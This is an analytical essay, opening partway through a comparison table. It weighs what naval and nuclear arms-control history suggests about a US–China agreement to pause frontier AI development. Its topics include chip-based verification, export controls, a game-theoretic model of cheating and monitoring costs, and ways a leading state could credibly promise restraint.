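| A countable object | Battleships, centrifuges | Chips yes, capabilities no |
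| Means of verification | Argentina and Brazil, Iran | Partly, and mostly with untested methods |
| A purely military programme | Battleships | No |
| Arsenals in state hands | Navies, nuclear weapons | No, but governments can control the companies |

### Leads and terms

Britain asked Germany to accept a naval lead that was large and long established. American AI companies are also ahead as they ask for restraint, but ChinaTalk puts their lead at only six to seven months. It could disappear if Chinese developers keep learning from American models, or grow quickly if AI speeds up AI research, so it is unclear which country a freeze would favour. A Chinese leader who expects to catch up soon has reason to refuse a freeze, while one who expects American labs to pull away has reason to accept one, as Kato Tomosaburo did in 1921 when he was sure that Japan would lose a naval race.

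The closest nuclear precedent for an offer from the leading country is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. They contrast it with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers supported once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers share such an interest over AI yet.

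Chip controls are unequal by design, since they restrict China and not the United States. A ban on training any model with more than a set amount of computing power would apply the same limit to both. It would still leave China behind, but countries can accept equal rules even when they start from unequal positions. Argentina and Brazil, for example, agreed to nuclear inspections of each other when Argentina had the more advanced nuclear industry.

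### Who depends on whom

South Korea gave up its plutonium plant when it needed American troops and loans. Many countries now depend similarly on the United States for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

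Countries could respond by building AI at home, as Argentina and Brazil built their own enrichment plants when foreign supply looked unreliable. Woodward and Rogoyski think this is only partly feasible for most countries, because the cost of training the leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year. The United States therefore has great leverage over these countries, but most of them have no frontier programme to restrain.

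China does have one, and the United States already withholds much of what it could threaten to cut off. If the chip controls will stay whether or not China complies, they give it no reason to comply. Washington could offer to lift them, but Chinese officials already discourage firms from buying American chips, so the offer is probably worth less than it would have been in 2022.

### What inspectors could count

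A treaty could limit battleships by number and tonnage. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore sign a limit on capability and honestly disagree about whether either had broken it.

Chips are easier to count. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime that would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Such a regime is more feasible now than it may be later, because a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have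 drafted an international agreement along these lines.

Counting chips has a drawback that counting ships did not, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today. Two years later, training an equally capable model would take about 1,100 chips at the slowest rate and about three at the fastest. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and eventually inspectors would have to look for groups of chips too small to find.

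Japan turned to cruisers and submarines when the Washington treaty capped its battleships. AI developers could respond to a cap in a similar way, by putting more effort into algorithms or spreading one training run across many small sites. Barnett therefore thinks a lasting agreement would also need to restrict some research, but researchers are harder to monitor than shipyards.

Inspection has encouraging precedents. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, governments could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Baker (2023), one of the works Hatz reviews, argues that verifying AI limits could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

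Verification gets much harder once a dangerous model exists. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Its owner also cannot prove that it has deleted every copy, because training creates many copies and even the largest openly available models occupy only about a terabyte. A ban on using such a model would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, than the Washington treaty. States may also keep inspectors out of military data centres, especially if they fear, as Iran does, that an enemy would use the findings to choose targets.

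### Revenue and private companies

Battleships earned no revenue, so tight budgets favoured naval limits in Germany and Japan. AI brings in money and has many civilian uses, which gives a finance ministry reasons to oppose a limit. Barnett expects this problem to grow as economies come to depend on AI and investors bet on further progress. He would let companies keep running existing models, which would make a limit less expensive. As an economic asset, AI is closer to plutonium reprocessing, which Japan and France defended as a source of energy, than to battleships.

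Private companies rather than armies build the leading models, but a rival may not see much difference. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power, and note that the Pentagon has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. The June 2026 directive showed that Washington can decide who uses a company's models. A Chinese official therefore has some reason to see a company's lead as a national one, and to doubt a slowdown that the company announces but the American government opposes.

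### Why a pause gets harder to keep

If the two governments did agree to stop, each would want to know that it could respond in time if the other cheated. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time they would have and how that time changes during a pause.

The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Without a pause, the leader takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

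If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it slows down as it gets closer. With constant speeds, the time it needs to catch up is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

where G is the gap when the leader stops, a is the speed of the follower's own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If diffusion starts out 3.9 times as fast as the follower's own research, a six-month lead takes twelve months to close. Twelve months is also the figure in the full model, where the speeds vary.

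A leader that holds back alone therefore has more time than its lead suggests, but the follower overtakes it after a year. A mutual pause can last longer because neither side is advancing, and both can use the time for safety research.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |
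| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% |

For the first year, a mutual pause is hardly safer than a one-sided one, but it can continue after that. These figures assume that the danger ends as soon as either country completes the 18-month stretch of progress. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it also finishes, the chance of catastrophe is 94% with the one-sided pause and 79% with the 24-month mutual pause.

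Both countries still have a reason to cheat. Gan gives each of them a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival fails to respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then roughly 2.5, the same as when both pause.

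The amount of monitoring required depends on how long a country that cheats would need to catch up. If catching up takes six months instead of twelve, inspectors must work twice as fast to have the same chance of detecting the cheating, which doubles the cost. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause. At the price Gan assumes, the agreement is worth having only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

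That time shrinks even if both countries comply. They have stopped training better models, but their computing power still doubles every six months, so the later a country starts cheating, the faster it can progress.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
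| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, although the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Other assumptions give very different dates.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
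| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Responding to a cheat takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the payoffs and took much of the rest from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in his own example the leader would still finish first after restarting. When he replaces his chosen risks with the scenario's much higher ones, the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the other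 country. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries might race because each expects the other to.

These choices have less effect on the shrinking response time, which results from the growth in computing power. The Washington treaty avoided the same problem with battleships by stopping countries from building them. An AI agreement that limited new chips as well as training would preserve more time to respond but leave fewer chips for civilian users.

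The gains in the model also depend on a pause saving money, which accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5. A pause in building battleships did save money, but a pause in AI development may not. If a pause saved nothing, the same formula would require a response time of nearly 27 months, and the agreement would not be worthwhile even at the start.

Gan leaves out national honour. Suppose the follower loses honour by signing an agreement that leaves it behind, and this reduces its gain by 0.3, or a fifth. It would then be willing to pay less for monitoring, and the agreement would stop being worthwhile after about 12 months instead of 18.9. So resentment could shorten an agreement even if it never made anyone build more.

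### Promising not to use an advantage

A country that is behind in AI also has to worry about what the leader would do after winning. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They describe this as restraint, although it would not require slowing AI development. They warn that without such an assurance, rivals might consider a preventive attack or develop AI recklessly to keep up.

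They identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a promise made today has to bind a much stronger country later, when the penalties that make it believable now may look trivial. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions can change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the existing ones. Iran experienced this when Trump left an agreement that the previous administration had signed.

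Many ordinary signals of goodwill fail because a government that secretly plans to dominate its rivals would send them too. It would spend money to show goodwill, for example, because it has even more to gain than a sincere government from keeping its rivals calm. Public promises may not help much either, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

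Patell and Guest see more promise in collateral that the United States would lose only if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today. Their more practical suggestions include requiring consultation with Congress before a first strike and adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to the rules that AI models follow.

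Some of these steps could backfire by suggesting that the United States expects to have alarming new weapons soon. But complete reassurance may be unnecessary, because a rival needs less persuading if it doubts that AI could give anyone such an advantage or that the United States would exploit it. Cebul and colleagues' survey suggests that a record of keeping bargains would help persuade a rival, though the bargain in their experiment did not involve an overwhelming shift in power.

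### Chip controls and the opening move

Supporters of chip controls have different reasons for thinking the controls could lead to an agreement. Barnett favours controls on chip-making equipment because a concentrated supply chain would be easier to monitor under a later agreement. O'Keefe (2024), as described by Hatz, proposes that a group of countries share the benefits of AI among members and restrict non-members' access to chips. This comes closer to using chips as leverage, because a country could gain access by joining. Another argument comes from Gan's model, in which slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would give the leader 1.5 more months to respond to cheating.

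However, the controls may undo these benefits over time. If they have sped up China's own chip industry, as CSIS argues, production will become less concentrated, which is what Barnett wants to avoid. China would also depend less on American technology, and in Gan's model there is less time to respond when the follower has more computing power of its own. The controls might therefore make an agreement easier to enforce in the next few years but harder afterwards.

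Others, including the Global Times and Lizzi Lee in September 2026, see the controls as a reason China would refuse an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues' reading of the Baruch Plan supports this view, since they conclude that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. But Hatz also cites Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who attribute the plan's failure to secrecy, domestic politics, growing Cold War tension and worries about sovereignty as well. China also agreed to an AI dialogue while the controls were in force. The controls probably make a slowdown less attractive to Beijing, but nothing so far shows that lifting them would be enough to get one.

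In Plan A, which Gan summarises, the AI Futures Project proposes a joint, conditional pause. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. This offers China reciprocal limits instead of asking it to stop. Gan replies that a five-year pause may last longer than the period in which either side could respond to a breach, unless monitoring becomes cheaper or responses become faster. He suggests scheduling an earlier restart or tightening the detection standard as the pause goes on. A more basic obstacle, according to Barnett, is that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspection today, though he thinks fear of a catastrophe could change their minds.

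Few writers propose that the United States slow AI development unilaterally and without conditions. Rendall and colleagues come fairly close, arguing that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They say the United States should avoid provoking a race and pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts. But their argument is about safety, and a government could do a good deal to make AI safer without stopping development.

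Critics reply that China would use a pause to catch up. Gan's model partly supports them. A rule that slowed the leader whenever its monthly risk got too high would raise the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it would take effect late enough for the follower to catch up with very dangerous systems of its own. But the same model suggests that the leader could pause for up to a year without being overtaken, and ChinaTalk expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too. A short pause with an end date and an invitation to join would therefore be less risky than the critics imply, but it would have to produce a response quickly.

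### Which inferences survive

Some historical lessons do not depend on the technology. A government can denounce a proposal and still accept part of it, as Japan did in 1930, so angry editorials in Beijing are poor evidence that China would reject every limit. Equal terms should still be easier to accept than unequal ones, and a promise not to exploit the other side matters at least as much as before. That promise is harder to make for AI, because the leader could become far stronger than Britain or the United States could have become by building more battleships.

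The Washington naval treaty suggests that a state may accept a limit it resents if it expects to lose a race. That could apply to China, but only if its leaders think they are losing, and a gap of six or seven months gives them little reason to be sure. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases apply less to China, which does not rely on American protection and is already under American controls. They are a better guide to how American allies might respond if the United States asked them to hold back.

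The successful first steps of the Cold War carry over least well to AI. Nixon and Kennedy both gave up things their governments had little immediate use for, whereas an American pause on frontier AI would interrupt work on a valuable technology that is still improving. Beijing might find that more convincing than Nixon's gesture, but Washington is less likely to do it for the same reason. Gorbachev's test moratorium is a closer match for how a rival might respond to a pause, since American officials refused to join it partly because they had not finished their own programme.

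Naval and nuclear history also offers little support for fixing a limit on AI for many years. A cap on battleship tonnage meant much the same thing in 1932 as in 1922, but the same amount of computing power could train a far more capable model after only two years. Rivals would also have less time to react to a breach than they did under the battleship treaty. An AI agreement would probably need frequent reviews and a limit on new chips, and the battleship treaty is not a good model for negotiating either with a country that wants to catch up.
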